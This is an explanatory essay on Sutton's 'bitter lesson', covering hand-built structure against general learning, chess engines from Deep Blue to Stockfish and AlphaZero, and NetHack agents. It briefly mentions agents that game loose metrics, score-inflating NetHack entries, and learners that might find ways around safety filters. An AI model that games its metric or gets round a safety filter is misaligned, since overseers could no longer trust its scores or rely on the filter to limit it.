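# Does learning at scale replace hand-built structure in AI agents?

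## The argument against building in knowledge, and what would test it

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal. Examples include a chess program, a walking robot and a language model that repairs software. Its designers can build in their own knowledge of the task, or they can give it a procedure for searching and learning. Hand-built structure is a person's knowledge of how to solve a task, built into an agent's actions, controllers, architecture or surrounding software. A general method assumes little about the task and improves with more computation or data. The main examples are search, which tries out many possibilities before acting, and learning, which uses data to adjust the agent.

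Researchers have disagreed about the merits of learning and hand-built structure for as long as the field has existed. In a 2019 essay, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods which use more computation beat built-in human knowledge in the long run, a claim he called the "bitter lesson". The claim matters for safety as well as performance, because some hand-built structure is meant to keep a system within bounds or open to inspection, and its designers need to know whether it will last.

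### Where a designer can put knowledge

Suppose a designer wants a four-legged robot to learn to walk through reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The designer can express the goal through the reward, with points for every metre forward and a penalty for falling. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the slides to their textbook, Sutton and Barto advise that a goal should specify what the agent should achieve, not how. If the designer follows this advice, knowledge of how to walk has to go somewhere other than the reward.

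Designers can build knowledge into the action space, the set of actions that a robot's policy may choose from. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which an agent chooses actions based on what it observes. Sutton and Barto note that actions can be as low-level as motor voltages or as high-level as accepting a job offer. A designer might let the policy drive every motor directly, or might let it choose only a stride length and a foot height, which ordinary software turns into leg movements. In the second case, every action the policy can choose is already a step of some kind.

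A designer can also build knowledge into a base controller, a ready-made controller that a learned policy adjusts or commands. The base controller might swing the legs in a fixed rhythm while the policy adds corrections on rough ground. The designer can also shape the policy itself, for instance by making the left and right legs share one mirrored rule so that the robot doesn't have to learn each side separately. Finally, the designer can add a hint to the reward, such as a bonus for lifting diagonally opposite feet together, although the textbook advises against this.

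For language models, the counterpart is the harness (also called a scaffold), the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and control loop. For example, the harness for a model that fixes bugs may offer only a few tools, or may make the model write a plan, edit the code and run the tests in that order, whatever the bug. The choice of tools restricts the model much as the menu of strides restricts the robot, and the set order of steps is like the ready-made gait.

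### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws the claim from 70 years of AI research. He observes that researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their agents. This is sensible because the available computation hardly changes over the few years of a typical project, which leaves domain knowledge as one of the only ways to do better.

Sutton grants that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term and satisfies whoever supplied it, but he argues that progress later levels off and the structure starts to get in the way. Encoding knowledge takes time away from work on methods that scale, and researchers grow attached to the approach they have invested in. The knowledge also complicates a system in ways that make it less able to use extra computation. Sutton also has a more general reason. He thinks space, objects, other agents and symmetries are endlessly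 complex, and that people's simple accounts of them will always fall short. He concludes that designers should build in only the methods that let an agent discover such things.

Computation gets exponentially cheaper. Search and learning seem to Sutton to be the two techniques that can use any amount of it, and he says the breakthrough eventually comes from people who scaled them up without building in knowledge.

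Chess and Go are his best-known examples, but he finds the same pattern in speech recognition. In a competition that DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s, some entrants programmed in what they knew about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unobserved states and use statistics to infer them from the sound. The statistical systems did much more computation and won. Deep learning later went further in this direction, with even less built-in knowledge and far larger training sets. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features with neural networks that performed much better.

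Hardly anyone disputes that researchers build knowledge in, or that it often helps. The argument depends mainly on the claim that built-in knowledge later obstructs progress, which Sutton makes more carefully than many who cite him. He writes that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", though in practice they tend to. This is a generalisation from history and not a proof, as he acknowledged in a 2025 interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton*. He said there that the lesson is an empirical observation about one 70-year period and need not apply to the next 70 years.

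The claim also lacks a deadline. If a hand-built structure still helps, a defender of the lesson can always reply that general methods will overtake it later. Testing the claim on a particular case requires knowing whether a general method would ever catch up and, if so, roughly how much data or computation it would need.

### Does human design disappear, or move?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that people were still contributing knowledge. His main example was the convolutional neural network, then the standard tool for labelling images. People designed its front end to handle objects appearing anywhere in the frame. Brooks estimated that making the network learn this too would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. Where nobody had supplied comparable knowledge, the results could be poor. One network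 for autonomous driving mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white.

More training images might fix that fault, but Brooks argues that this only hides the human work, because somebody must then assemble the images and encode the knowledge in their labels. He wants to count all the human ingenuity a system needs, wherever it is applied, along with the money and electricity. By his figures, a self-driving car's computers drew about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

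Events have favoured Sutton on convolution. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, observe that since the essay appeared, convolutional networks have largely given way to methods with even weaker built-in structure. Brooks also feared that every new problem would need a new chip designed around a particular network. However, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) describes a movement towards similar transformer-based architectures for images, language and tabular data, and similar networks can share hardware.

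However, weaker structure is still structure, and Ebtekar and colleagues show why some must remain. Suppose an agent must learn a rule that assigns one of 19 outputs to each of the numbers 0 to 18. It has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and must predict what 0 gives. About 288 quintillion rules fit all three observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers. An agent that guesses 0 is favouring simple rules, and that preference did not come from the observations. Experience with earlier problems cannot supply it without some initial preference, because working out what kind of rule to expect is itself a learning problem that observations alone cannot settle. Every learner that does better than chance starts with a prior, an assumption that makes it favour some solutions before it has seen data.

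Brooks is therefore right that human design persists. Whether this weakens Sutton's argument depends on the kind of design. An architecture that serves thousands of tasks is a general method in Sutton's sense, the kind he asks designers to work on, but a gait for one robot is not. Brooks counts both as human ingenuity. That is fair when counting how much work people do, but Sutton's narrower claim, about knowledge of particular tasks, mostly holds. Sutton partly conceded the point about design in 2025. He told Patel that when today's networks generalize well from one situation to another, it is because researchers tinkered until they found a representation that did so, and that the standard training procedure does nothing to ensure it.

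### When data is the limit

Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, made a different objection in the spring of 2019. His essay *Do We Still Need Models or Just More Data and Compute?* argues that Sutton considers computation but leaves out data. It starts from a standard trade-off in statistics, that the less data a learner has, the more it needs human knowledge to fill the gaps. On this view, Go is a poor guide to other problems because a program that contains the rules can generate as many games as anyone wants. A self-driving car has no such supply of data for the rare situations it meets on public roads.

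*Combining Generative and Discriminative Models for Hybrid Inference* (2019), from Welling's group, tests the trade-off on recovering a moving object's path from noisy measurements. The group compared a Kalman smoother, a classical algorithm that uses equations of motion written by an engineer, with a neural network that had to learn the motion from examples. A hybrid ran the equations and added a learned correction. It could benefit from both approaches across different amounts of data, as one would expect if equations matter most when examples are few and learning matters most when they are plentiful. The group also cautioned that moving a path to a position absent from the training data might reduce the network's accuracy.

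One answer to Welling is that general methods can produce their own data by acting and observing what happens. Another is that the world has a great deal of data left. At a press conference reported in HLFF's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore*, the computer-vision researcher Alexei Efros said that text has already run out, after 2,000 years of human culture. He was much more optimistic about images, video and data from robots' tactile sensors.

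These answers apply better in some domains than in others. Trial and error is much easier in a simulator than on a physical robot, where data remains scarce. Trial and error also needs some measure of success. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) points out that Sutton took his examples from fields where success is easy to quantify. A chess game has a winner, and a transcript can be compared with what the speaker said. Most organisations struggle to define their objectives. An agent that optimises a loose metric may learn to game it, and more computation does not fix the metric.

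### Sutton on language models

Large language models are the hardest case to classify. They learn by a general method and use enormous amounts of computation, yet they learn from text that people wrote. That text is human knowledge, though it is not hand-built structure in the sense above, since no designer wrote it into the agent. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (ICLR Blogposts), Anna Rogers argues that Sutton's essay concerned the knowledge of researchers and left a loophole for the knowledge in training data. Text generated by a model does not close the loophole, she argues, because that model learned from people too. She concludes that scaling has deepened the dependence on handcrafted knowledge. She is also wary of having models learn from live interactions instead, because a company that let its customer-service chatbot do so would expose its customers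 to the chatbot's errors.

Sutton himself called it an interesting question whether language models are a case of the lesson. He told Patel that they use massive computation, up to the limits of the internet, but also put in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. If that happens, language models would be another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

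Patel asked why developers could not start with a language model, using its knowledge of human text as a prior, and train it further by experience. Sutton replied that a prior must be a belief about something one can check. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an initial hunch about it can turn out true or false. He argued that a system that imitates text has no goal and therefore no right thing to say, so it has nothing to form a hunch about. He also said that people could in principle start with human knowledge and scale up afterwards, but that this has always turned out badly in practice. He suggested that they get locked into the approach, though he said he was speculating about the reason.

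Sutton's objection about priors is much weaker when developers train a language model on tasks with checkable answers. Patel cited models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad solutions are either correct or incorrect, so knowledge from human text can serve as a prior by Sutton's own definition. Sutton replied that mathematics is more like planning, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. That reply limits his objection to a narrower range of tasks. The historical point remains, and it is a prediction that later systems can confirm or refute.

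### A crossover in numbers

A calculation with made-up formulas shows what it would mean for the lesson to hold in one case and fail in another. Suppose that after *n* training examples a structured learner has an error of 0.05 + 1/√*n*, and a general learner has an error of 10/√*n*.

The terms with √*n* are the error due to lack of data, and they fall to a tenth whenever the data grows a hundredfold. The structured learner has only a tenth as much of this error as its rival because its built-in knowledge leaves it much less to learn. But that knowledge is slightly wrong. For example, a built-in gait might suit floors better than gravel. The 0.05 is the resulting error, which no amount of data removes.

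| Training examples | Structured, slightly wrong | General | Structured, exactly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.150 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 32,400 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.051 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The two errors are equal when 9/√*n* = 0.05, which gives √*n* = 180 and *n* = 32,400. This is the crossover, the amount of data or computation beyond which the general method does better than the structured one. The second and third columns show all four of Sutton's observations: somebody built knowledge in, it helped greatly at 100 examples, the structured method's error levelled off just above 0.05, and the general method overtook it.

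The crossover depends heavily on how wrong the structure is. Halving the floor to 0.025 moves the crossover to 129,600 examples, four times as many as before. If a team tests both learners at 10,000 examples and the structured one wins, the team has learned little about what will happen at a million.

If the structure is exactly true, the floor of 0.05 disappears and the curves never cross. The general learner then needs 100 times as many examples as the structured one to reach any given error. To reach 0.01, for example, it needs a million rather than 10,000. The difference in error still shrinks, from 0.9 at 100 examples to 0.009 at a million, so a developer with abundant data might reasonably decide that the structure is no longer worth the trouble. Some fields claim to have such exact knowledge. Sutton listed symmetries among the things to leave out, but *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned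 Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026), on neural networks that model the interactions between atoms, reports the argument that in physics symmetries and conservation laws are "not heuristics but truths about the world".

### Priors and limits

The floor in the example depends on the assumption that the learner cannot correct its built-in knowledge. Designers can supply the same knowledge in a form that data can override or in a form that the learner cannot change. The word "prior" is best kept for the first form, since the second is a limit.

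The puzzle with 19 numbers shows the difference between preferring lines and allowing only lines. With arithmetic that wraps round at 19, Ebtekar and colleagues count 361 straight-line rules and 130,321 rules that are cubic or simpler. Only one line fits the three observations, and it predicts that 0 gives 0. If the true rule is a cubic on which 0 gives 9, a learner that prefers lines but allows cubics will first guess 0. After seeing the 9, it will find that no line fits and switch to the only cubic that passes through all four points. A learner restricted to lines will still have the wrong rule after seeing all 19 answers.

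The designer of the walking robot has the same choice. The ready-made gait is a prior if the policy can cancel the base controller's output completely, and a limit if the policy can shift each joint by only a few degrees. In a harness, advice in the prompt to run the tests first is a prior, and the lack of a tool for opening web pages is a limit. Some cases fall in between, because overriding a strong enough prior may take more data than anyone will ever collect.

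*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* favours priors, and presents evidence that flexible models with a soft preference for simple solutions can compete whether data is scarce or plentiful. If that held generally, much of the conflict that Sutton describes would go away, because designers could build in knowledge that helps early on without causing a plateau later. But such knowledge is hard to build in. A commenter on Brooks's post described the trick as encoding knowledge so that it constrains incorrect solutions but not correct ones, and thought it far from obvious how to do this.

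### What a test has to separate

People arguing about the bitter lesson often conflate three questions: whether a structure helps now, whether its advantage shrinks with scale, and whether it becomes a hindrance.

The way to test whether a structure helps now is to compare agents with and without it on the same task, with equal data and computation. Both versions must be well made, because if a clumsy controller loses to a well-trained network, we learn about that controller but little else.

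Testing whether the advantage shrinks requires making the same comparison at several scales and specifying what is growing, which may be the training data, the computation, or, for a harness, the ability of the model inside it. The answer also depends on how the advantage is measured. In the example where the structure is exactly true, the advantage shrinks when measured as the difference in error but stays constant when measured by the data each learner needs.

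A structure is a hindrance only if removing it improves performance. A shrinking advantage does not show this, because the advantage can approach zero without becoming negative. Even an observed reversal may be noise. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) compares neural-network designs on insurance data and finds that a different design takes the lead at about two million examples. The gap there was 0.00004 on the study's measure of error, less than the variation between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. When the researchers compared the runs in pairs, the design that had appeared to fall behind came out ahead.

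Structure that exists for safety should not be judged on performance alone. A safety filter, a component outside the learner that blocks or corrects actions judged unsafe, is meant to limit the learner, and it would be useless if the learner's data could override it. Some hindrance is therefore expected. The performance, money or time given up to keep a structure that makes a system safer is its safety cost. Developers have to decide whether to keep accepting that cost once a general method does better without the structure. They also need to know whether the structure can still limit a learner that has become good at finding ways around it.

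## Chess and Go: search and self-play replace written strategy

Sutton's argument relies most on board games. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Sutton credits the win to massive, deep search, and recalls the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of chess. But Deep Blue also contained a good deal of human knowledge. People had written its rules for judging a position, and the strongest chess programs kept using such rules for about two more decades. Developers then removed the human knowledge in stages, so we can compare how well programs played after each step.

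### How a program uses written chess knowledge

A chess program can rarely look ahead to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and uses an evaluation function to estimate who stands better in the positions it reaches. To write this function by hand, programmers choose features of a position, give each a weight and add up the results. The most basic feature is material, the value of the pieces on the board. Towards Data Science's *Dissecting Stockfish Part 2* lists others from Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program (or "engine"), including the squares each side controls and the shelter around the king. Many of the changes that contributors proposed to Stockfish were small adjustments to the weights.

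In an example with made-up weights, White is a pawn ahead (+1.0), but two of the pawns that sheltered White's king are gone (−0.3 each) and White has two pawns stuck one behind the other (−0.2). The total is +0.2, so the program rates White's position as slightly better.

The search compares such totals on the assumption that each side picks its best move. Suppose White's first candidate move leads to +0.2 after Black's best reply. The program then tries a second move and finds that Black can respond by winning a knight, which leaves White at −2.8. It can reject the second move without checking Black's other replies, because this reply already makes it worse than the first. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves much of the work without changing the answer.

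The total can mislead in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen has just taken a defended pawn, White looks a pawn up but is about to lose the queen. Programs therefore play out the captures before they evaluate the position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes more knowledge in the 2016 version of Stockfish: rules of thumb about which moves to examine first and which to skip, a book of openings, and tables of perfect play for endings with six or sometimes seven pieces.

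### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Go had less written strategy to replace. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that no scientist found successful rules of thumb for it. DeepMind's AlphaGo instead used neural networks that learned from records of human games and then from self-play, meaning games against copies of itself. A tree search used the networks to choose which moves to explore. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

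AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped the human games and learned only from self-play, starting from random moves. It also dropped hand-chosen inputs such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones. After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. Part of that result came from a better network design, but DeepMind also trained the new design on human games for comparison. The network trained on human games was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within a day, which is the kind of crossover Sutton predicts.

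AlphaGo Zero still relied on one fact about Go, that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. This let DeepMind turn each position into eight training examples. The rules of chess and shogi (Japanese chess) lack those symmetries, so later in 2017 DeepMind stopped using them in AlphaZero to let one method learn all three games. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, with almost identical settings.

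AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, **p**, and an expected result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The search then simulates continuations. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often. After 800 simulations, the share of visits to each move gives a new set of probabilities, **π**, and the program picks its move from these. When the game ends with result *z*, training adjusts the network to reduce

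(*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term teaches the network to predict who will win, and the second to predict what the search will prefer. A better network makes the next search better, which in turn gives the network better examples to learn from.

AlphaZero used none of the chess knowledge built into Stockfish. In 100 games against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat the shogi champion program Elmo, with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. The programs in the chess match did not have equal computing power, since AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on 64 threads of ordinary processors. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, but did far more arithmetic on each. It also gained more than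 Stockfish from extra thinking time.

AlphaZero kept some hand-built structure. It used the exact rules to work out the position after each move, and its network was laid out to match the board. For chess and shogi, DeepMind also encoded each move as a starting square plus a direction and distance. When DeepMind replaced this encoding with a plain list of all possible moves, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost the same.

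MuZero, which DeepMind published in full in 2020, searched using a learned model of what follows each move instead of the game's rules. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari video games, for which nobody had supplied a usable set of rules. DeepMind still told MuZero which moves were legal in the current position, and used the real rules to run its practice games and decide who had won.

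### Stockfish changes its evaluation

AlphaZero replaced everything at once, so its victory could not show which part of Stockfish was limiting its strength. Stockfish's developers made a much cleaner comparison in August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that they added a small neural network that could replace the hand-written evaluation, and left the search unchanged. The network came from shogi programs. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine can update part of the calculation instead of starting again.

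The network roughly halved Stockfish's search speed, according to *Stockfish NNUE*, but still made the engine about 90 Elo points stronger at equal thinking time. On the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess, a 90-point lead means scoring about 63% of the available points. Some knowledge from the old evaluation remained at first. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) notes that the network learned from the scores of an earlier Stockfish, which used human rules of thumb.

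Stockfish's developers froze the hand-written evaluation but kept it in the program. By the time they removed it, it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network, according to the documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. The gap grew partly because people were improving only the network.

The developers removed the classical evaluation in July 2023, with pull request 4674. They estimated that this weakened the engine by roughly 2 Elo, according to their explanation, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the version without the old code did slightly worse every time. Its worst result was 24,916 wins and 25,592 losses.

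The developers accepted this loss because the old evaluation made up about a quarter of the code, yet the engine used it only when one side was so far ahead in material that a quick, rough estimate was good enough. They had hoped it might supply useful inputs to the network or the search, but it never did. They also expected the 2-point loss to shrink in longer games.

In 2023 the old evaluation still helped a little as a supplement to the network, so removing it did not improve performance. Using it in place of the network would have made the engine much weaker. It also took up programmers' time, which is one of the drawbacks Sutton describes. The next release, Stockfish 16.1, used a second, smaller network for easily decided positions. In 2026 the developers removed that network too, in Stockfish 19, and the engine improved in positions that the small network had judged badly.

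### What people still design

Much of Stockfish is still designed by hand. Programmers wrote the code that generates legal moves, and they keep refining the alpha-beta search, including its rules for what to examine closely and what to skip. They have also been adding chess knowledge to the network's inputs. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, has inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. Each release gained up to about 45 Elo over its predecessor, though other changes contributed.

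The old evaluation fixed how much a threat was worth, but with these inputs the network learns that from data and can ignore an input that does not help. The inputs therefore act as a prior without limiting what the network can learn. They make sense in a network that has to be very fast. A larger network could work out the threats for itself, but the extra calculation would leave less time for search.

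This mixture has beaten Leela Chess Zero, the engine closest to AlphaZero. Leela is open-source, builds on AlphaZero's method, and has been Stockfish's main rival for years. In the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, Stockfish won 36 games against Leela, drew 43 and lost 21, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Stockfish won the next final, in early 2026, by 59 points to 41 against a newcomer, Reckless.

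But Stockfish also depends on Leela. Stockfish's developers now train its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network, whereas the 2020 version learned from Stockfish's own scores. Stockfish, the strongest engine, therefore gets much of its chess judgement from a descendant of AlphaZero and relies on human engineering to apply that judgement quickly.

### Can search go too?

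Search is a general method, but people had to build it into every program described so far. Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network could play without it. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning for each legal move in each position, spending 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the estimates. To play, it scores every legal move and chooses the one with the highest score, without considering any replies.

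The largest version had 270 million parameters and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site it managed only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that people resign lost games while programs play on. They also ran a tournament of their own:

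| Player | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the labels | not tested | 2711 |

Search added 478 rating points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela, with only 400 simulations per move. The transformer finished 412 points below the version of Stockfish used to train it. Larger networks did better, but doubling the size from 136 to 270 million parameters added only 40 points. At that rate, closing the gap would take about ten more doublings, or a network about a thousand times larger, though the rate may not hold. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether scale alone would be enough.

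The transformer also shows how hard it is to remove search completely. Stockfish searched to produce every label in the training data, so most of the search happened before any game began. The games on Lichess still used some search, because in winning positions the transformer sometimes switched between different ways of winning and never finished. When it gave each of its five best moves at least a 99% chance of winning, the researchers checked with Stockfish and played Stockfish's choice.

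Adapting a model to chess helped even without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes a transformer built specifically for playing strength. Ruoss and colleagues report that it beats their own model at a similar size while using less computation, and they attribute this to its chess-specific adaptations.

General language models have had much less success. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess rankings that Google DeepMind runs with the data-science site Kaggle. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) describes their written reasoning as drawing on piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety, the same ideas programmers once wrote into Stockfish. Models from the first half of 2026 played more like casual players than masters, though later ones may be better.

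A stronger result, from Princeton in October, depended on a specialised network from the chess engine Leela, which researchers joined to a small language model so that the combined system could explain its moves in words. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine Is Removed* (2026) reports Elo ratings of 2697 for the combined system, 2987 for the Leela network alone and 514 for the language model without the network.

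### Why games suit the general method

Chess and Go have exact rules, so a program can work out the consequences of any sequence of moves without error. MuZero learned to predict those consequences, but only after playing a great many games in which the real rules determined each new position.

The score is also exact. The rules decide who has won, and the designers want the program to win, so a program that raises its score is getting better at the game. The designers could remove the hand-written evaluation because nobody has to write down what good play looks like.

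Practice also requires no examples from people, and nothing breaks when the program loses. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. Played one at a time, at an hour each, those games would have taken about 5,000 years. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play them, and a developer who could pay for more chips could have more games. Welling's objection to Sutton was that few problems come with such a supply of data. A robot can get similar practice in simulation, but the simulator only approximates real-world physics.

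## NetHack: written bots against learned agents

Hand-written programs beat learned ones by a wide margin in a 2021 contest at NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987. Networks trained on games the winning program had played also fell far short of it. This happened even though NetHack has exact rules and practice games take little compute, the same conditions that suit general methods in chess and Go.

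### Why the game is hard

The player must descend through about 50 levels of a dungeon, take an amulet from the bottom, and carry it back up to offer it to a god. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so an agent cannot memorise a route. Death is permanent and sends the player back to the start of a different dungeon. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) puts the length of a winning game at hundreds of thousands of steps, and one mistake at any point can end it.

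The game also has hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects, and explains little about them. Most people learn from strategy guides and a large wiki. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026), a post from the software-testing company Antithesis, calls reading the game's source code practically a rite of passage for enthusiasts.

NetHack also lacks an advantage that board games get from self-play. A chess program playing against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, and one side wins unless the game is drawn, so even a beginner gets useful feedback. NetHack has one player and does not get easier for beginners. An agent that starts from random moves will die early in almost every game and have no wins to learn from.

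### The 2021 challenge

Hambro and colleagues ran a competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to compare hand-written and learned agents directly. It drew 483 entrants and 631 submissions. Each finalist could enter three versions of their agent, and the organisers ran each version for 4,096 games. They rotated the starting character, because a wizard or a tourist needs very different play from a samurai. They ranked agents by number of wins, then by median in-game score, which rewards actions such as killing monsters, collecting gold and descending further into the dungeon.

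No agent won a game, so agents were ranked by median score. A hand-written program called AutoAscend came first with a median of 5,300, nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry in the neural track. Hand-written programs took all three top places. Even this comparison favors learning, because RAPH was a hybrid. Its designers wrote rules for eating, exploring and choosing what to do next, and trained a network only to fight.

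AutoAscend was still a poor player by human standards. Hambro and colleagues describe 5,300 as just above a beginner's score, while winning human games average 6.98 million. Some entrants also raised their scores without getting closer to a win by keeping weak characters on the first level, away from dangerous monsters, where the characters often starved.

### How AutoAscend plays

AutoAscend has two main parts. One reads the screen and keeps a record of the game, including maps of levels the character has left, the monsters in view and the character's inventory. The other uses this record to choose among strategies, which are routines for jobs such as exploring a level, fighting or finding food.

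Some strategies can interrupt others. If a monster appears while the character is exploring, the fighting strategy takes over, and if the character is then badly hurt, emergency healing takes over. The overall plan, according to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), is to stay on the first dungeon level until the character reaches experience level 8 and then descend quickly.

AutoAscend's fighting strategy scores each of 34 possible actions and picks the one with the highest score. The character can move, strike, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions, wait, or write "Elbereth", a word that scares off some monsters. The designers also wrote three rules for food. The character eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full, eats its stored rations when hungry, and prays when fainting, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer.

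AutoAscend's designers also combined sequences of keystrokes into single actions. Throwing a dagger, for example, takes one key to start the throw, one to pick the dagger and one to give the direction. An agent with five things to throw and eight directions to throw them in, pressing the challenge's 113 keys at random, would complete a throw about once in 36,000 attempts.

### Training networks on the bot's games

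In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) tested whether a network could learn to play like AutoAscend from recordings of its games. They modified the bot to record which of its eleven main strategies it was using at each step, and collected about 110,000 games containing more than three billion steps. They then trained networks to predict the bot's next keystroke from the screen.

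Their baseline was an LSTM, a network that carries a running summary of the game from step to step. They tried adding a hierarchy like AutoAscend's, in which the network first predicts the strategy and then hands over to a small sub-network for that strategy. They also tried adding a transformer, and letting the networks continue to learn by trial and error. Each network trained for 48 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU). These were the mean scores:

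| Network | Imitation only | Imitation plus reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 658 | 1,204 |
| LSTM with hierarchy | 931 | 1,551 |
| LSTM and transformer | 1,318 | 1,326 |
| LSTM and transformer with hierarchy | 1,151 | 1,346 |

AutoAscend averaged 8,556, more than five times the best of these.

The hierarchy raised the plain LSTM's score by 41%. Enlarging the LSTM's output network without dividing it did not produce a similar gain, so the extra size does not explain the improvement. But the same hierarchy lowered the transformer version's score by 13% when that version was trained by imitation alone. Piterbarg and colleagues suggest that hierarchy helps a network that fits the data poorly and hurts one that fits it too closely. Reinforcement learning then removed the difference between the two transformer versions.

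Larger models and more training games did not close the gap between the learned agents and the written bots. A transformer version with 98.9 million parameters scored worse than one with 50.8 million. As the number of training games rose from 10 to 100,000, the gains shrank and the mean score levelled off at around 1,000.

Piterbarg and colleagues conclude that more demonstrations alone will not match AutoAscend. That is reasonable for their networks, but they trained them for two days on one GPU, which is very little compute compared with the 5,000 chips that played AlphaZero's practice games. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) gives some reason to expect more from larger runs, because it found that an agent's average return in the game improves smoothly as it gets better at predicting the demonstrator's actions.

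Memory may also be part of the problem. The transformer's context covered 64 steps at a time, while AutoAscend's games typically lasted about 27,000. When Piterbarg and colleagues removed the LSTM's running summary, the score fell sharply. AutoAscend avoids this difficulty because its designers wrote code to store every map.

### Language models with and without ready-made functions

Language models are trained on text about NetHack before they play it. Kenny (2026), a developer who builds harnesses for the game, observes in the blog post *An LLM Beat NetHack* that a model can explain an interaction with a monster well and then fail to apply that knowledge.

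Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, measured how much hand-built structure helps. They wrote 78 "skills", ready-made functions that an agent can call for jobs such as exploring, fighting and escaping. Fourteen language models averaged a score of 84 with basic game commands and 318 with the skills. The skills also cut the cost per game by 86%, because ordinary code carried out many of the steps.

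Models that could use both the functions and basic commands did almost as well as with the functions alone, and could cope when no function fitted. In one game, a guard told GPT-5's character to drop its gold, which none of the functions could do. The model used basic commands to drop the gold and leave, then went back to the exploring function. The functions therefore act as a prior that the model can override, but they limit what it can do if basic commands are unavailable.

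Cupiał and colleagues also trained two small models by reinforcement learning, and report that training widened the advantage of the functions. For one of them, Qwen-3.5-4B, the gap in score grew from 180 points to 340, but the ratio between the scores shrank from about six to one before training to two to one afterwards. In dungeon depth, both the gap and the ratio grew. Each agent got the same number of decisions, but one function call can cover many game steps, so the agents with functions may have seen more of the game.

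### Does the written bot still lead?

The best of the trained models in that study averaged a score of 1,016, about an eighth of AutoAscend's. But it reached dungeon level 5.9 on average, compared with 3.1 for AutoAscend in Piterbarg and colleagues' tests. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different task settings. However, AutoAscend spends a long time gaining experience near the surface, which fits its high score and shallow depth.

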